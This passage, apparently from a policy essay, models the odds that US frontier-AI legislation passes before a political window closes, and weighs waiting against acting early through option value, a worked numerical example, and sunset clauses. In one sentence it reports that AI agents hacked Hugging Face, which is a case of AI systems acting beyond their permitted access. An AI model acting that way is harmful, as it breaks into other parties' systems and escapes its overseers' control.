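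Kingdon's policy windows also reopen, but the formula leaves this out. If a shut window reopens with probability r each year, where r is above zero, and nothing else changes, a law will pass eventually, and the average wait is (1 + h/r) / p years. The table keeps p at 25 percent and h at 15 percent.

| Chance per year that a shut window reopens (r) | Law within 4 years | Law within 10 years | Average wait |
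|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 62% | A law may never pass |
| 10% | 56% | 72% | 10 years |
| 30% | 58% | 82% | 6 years |
| 50% | 59% | 87% | 5.2 years |

The possibility that a closed window reopens makes a large difference over ten years and almost none over four. It can therefore reassure someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s but not someone who expects it before 2031, even if both agree on every number in the table.

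### What the precedents can fix

The best evidence for p, the yearly chance that a law passes, is Baumgartner and colleagues' sample of lobbying issues. Policy on those issues changed at a rate of about 17 percent a year in the first two years and 8 percent a year in the next two. The Metaculus forecast for 2029 implies a p of about 15 percent. If p is 15 percent and h, the yearly chance that the window shuts for good, is the same, the chance that a law passes before the window shuts is one in two.

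The election probably raised p. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress whose statements take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and called action in 2027 "tractable." An AI model did the initial grading, and Amram checked the House results less thoroughly than the Senate's. It is also much easier for members to express concern than to vote for regulation.

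Individual windows have shut quickly. The tobacco bill of 1998 died about a year after the deal behind it, and senators gave up on Waxman-Markey 18 months after President Obama took office. If windows last 12 to 18 months on average, each has a roughly 50 to 60 percent chance of shutting within a year, far above the 15 percent in the example. But all of these windows reopened. The House took about ten years to pass another major tobacco bill and twelve to pass another climate bill, while children's online safety returned to a vote within two years. These gaps imply that r, the yearly chance of reopening, is between 8 and 50 percent.

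AI has apparently been through one such cycle already. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, safety was "top of mind" for many policymakers in 2023, before the political winds "shifted dramatically." Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the other direction to April 2026. If the federal window shut when Trump took office in January 2025, it reopened after 15 months. But one cycle can't establish a rate, and this one ended only because a model had alarming new abilities.

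The window didn't clearly shut for good in any of the three older industries. The years since each industry's warning total about 105. If each year were a separate trial, having no permanent closings would suggest with 95 percent confidence that h is below 3 percent. That bound is far too tight, because the years within one industry aren't separate trials, and the climate window may have shut for good without anyone being able to tell yet. If each industry counts as one trial, the same method gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the share of industries that permanently escape strong regulation. A fourth case with the same result would lower that bound only to 53 percent.

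### The value of waiting

Waiting can be right even if the window might close, because legislators may learn something. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it is worth preserving. Because developers can build later but can't restore the area once they have built on it, leaving it alone has an extra benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Economists now call this benefit option value, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

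Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the company should wait even though the factory looks profitable.

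Sceptics can treat a regulation like the factory, since a law is hard to undo and legislators will know more next year. Amodei writes that if a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95 percent of its compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy. Anthropic could revise that policy, but he notes that legislation is much harder to change. He argues that this made transparency the right goal in 2023 and 2024, but that the risks are now clear enough to justify mandatory testing and giving the government power to block releases.

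Supporters of early rules can use the same theory. Releasing a dangerous model's weights is also irreversible, and so is letting an economy come to depend on a technology. The option to regulate later is valuable only if legislators can still use it.

David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that people should favor decisions that are easy to correct, rather than try to forecast the harm.

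### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that frontier AI will cause serious harm, at a cost of $100 billion. A rule that costs $10 billion would prevent the harm, and waiting two years would reveal whether the danger is real.

If legislators act now, they avoid an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 10, so acting is worth 20. If they wait, they adopt the rule only when the danger is real, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 10) = 27 if they can still pass it. The value of waiting is therefore 27 multiplied by the probability that the window is still open.

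The choices are equal when that chance is 20/27, or 74 percent. Waiting is therefore the worse choice once the closing rate exceeds about 14 percent a year if the window can shut once a year, or about 15 percent if it can shut at any moment. Waiting is worth 24 at a closing rate of 5 percent and 13 at 30 percent.

The example leaves out a lot. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the closing rate above which legislators should act now.

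| Change to the example | Break-even closing rate | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | – |
| If the danger is real, the harm has a 20% chance of arriving during the wait | 4% | Acting |
| After two years, the evidence is right only 80% of the time | Under 1% | Acting |
| The early rule is badly designed and prevents only 70% of the harm | 36% | Waiting |
| A shut window has an even chance of reopening in time | 31% | Waiting |
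| Legislators can repeal the early rule after two years and save 8 of its cost of 10 | 3% | Acting |

If more than about a quarter of the harm would occur during the two-year wait, waiting is the worse choice even if the window is certain to stay open. But passing a law doesn't remove this risk immediately. Hashim and colleagues point out that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the three December bills, would take effect only after 18 months.

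The original example already assumes that the early rule can't be repealed, since society bears the full loss of 10 even when AI turns out to be safe. That assumption favors waiting, and it may be too pessimistic, since Congress quickly cut the 2022 clean energy subsidies. The case for waiting would be stronger still if a bad early rule also blocked a better one.

Learning about the danger can also change the politics. Waiting helps only if the danger turns out to be real, so the estimate should be the chance that the window is open in that case. A public accident reveals the danger and makes legislators more willing to act. Participants in a Metaculus workshop expected little meaningful American policy before 2027, but thought an AI incident would make it more likely. OpenAI's agents then hacked Hugging Face, which led California to plan stricter rules but produced no federal law. Waiting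 is much less useful if the evidence stays inside a lab or comes from a catastrophe.

The precedents don't settle whether AI is above or below the break-even rate. Windows close temporarily at a rate well over 15 percent a year, but permanent closings seem to be less frequent than 15 percent a year. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether a closed window reopens before the harm arrives.

### Rules that can change

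Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a related choice in *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), which is how fast to adopt a new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, the technology raises productivity, but businesses that have adopted it may be unable to give it up after a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

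Their result reverses the sceptics' argument, because here using the technology is hard to undo, while restricting it preserves the option to use it later. But the model covers how many industries use AI, not whether developers submit to audits, and it assumes an ideal regulator who can act at any time. Adding the possibility that the regulator's window to act might close would strengthen the case for setting up controls early.

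Joshua Gans replied in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that if people discover AI's harms mainly by using it, slow adoption delays the discovery. Faster adoption may then be better, especially if people can reverse the adoption later. This is a good objection to a general slowdown, but it applies much less to incident reports and outside tests, which produce information while companies keep selling their products.

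Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator that doesn't know what developers are privately learning. They treat research as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb can't unlearn it. The policy they find best leaves development untaxed up to a firm limit, which the regulator can move if it learns more. This resembles a threshold that a new AI model may cross only after passing tests. The regulator needs enough expertise to know when to move the limit.

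Legislators could also act now and add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it and so, in principle, lets them change course. Suppose the rule in the example costs 2 in its first two years and 8 afterward, and expires after two years. If AI proves safe, letting the rule expire saves society the 8. If AI proves dangerous, legislators have to renew the rule, which they can do only if political conditions are still right. The sunset clause is better than a permanent rule only if a needed renewal has at least an 80 percent chance of passing.

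Renewing a law is often easier than passing a new one, because an agency and its supporters already exist. But when a law has a sunset clause, opponents can end it just by preventing a vote on renewal. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause, let the ban lapse in 2004 and has never restored it. A sunset clause on frontier AI regulation would give the industry the same advantage on a known date, perhaps after years of further growth.

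Congress could keep the flexibility without that risk by making the basic duties permanent, letting an agency update the tests, and requiring a public review every two years. The rules would then stay in force if legislators did nothing. Congress could put the expiry date on the override of state laws instead, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act did.
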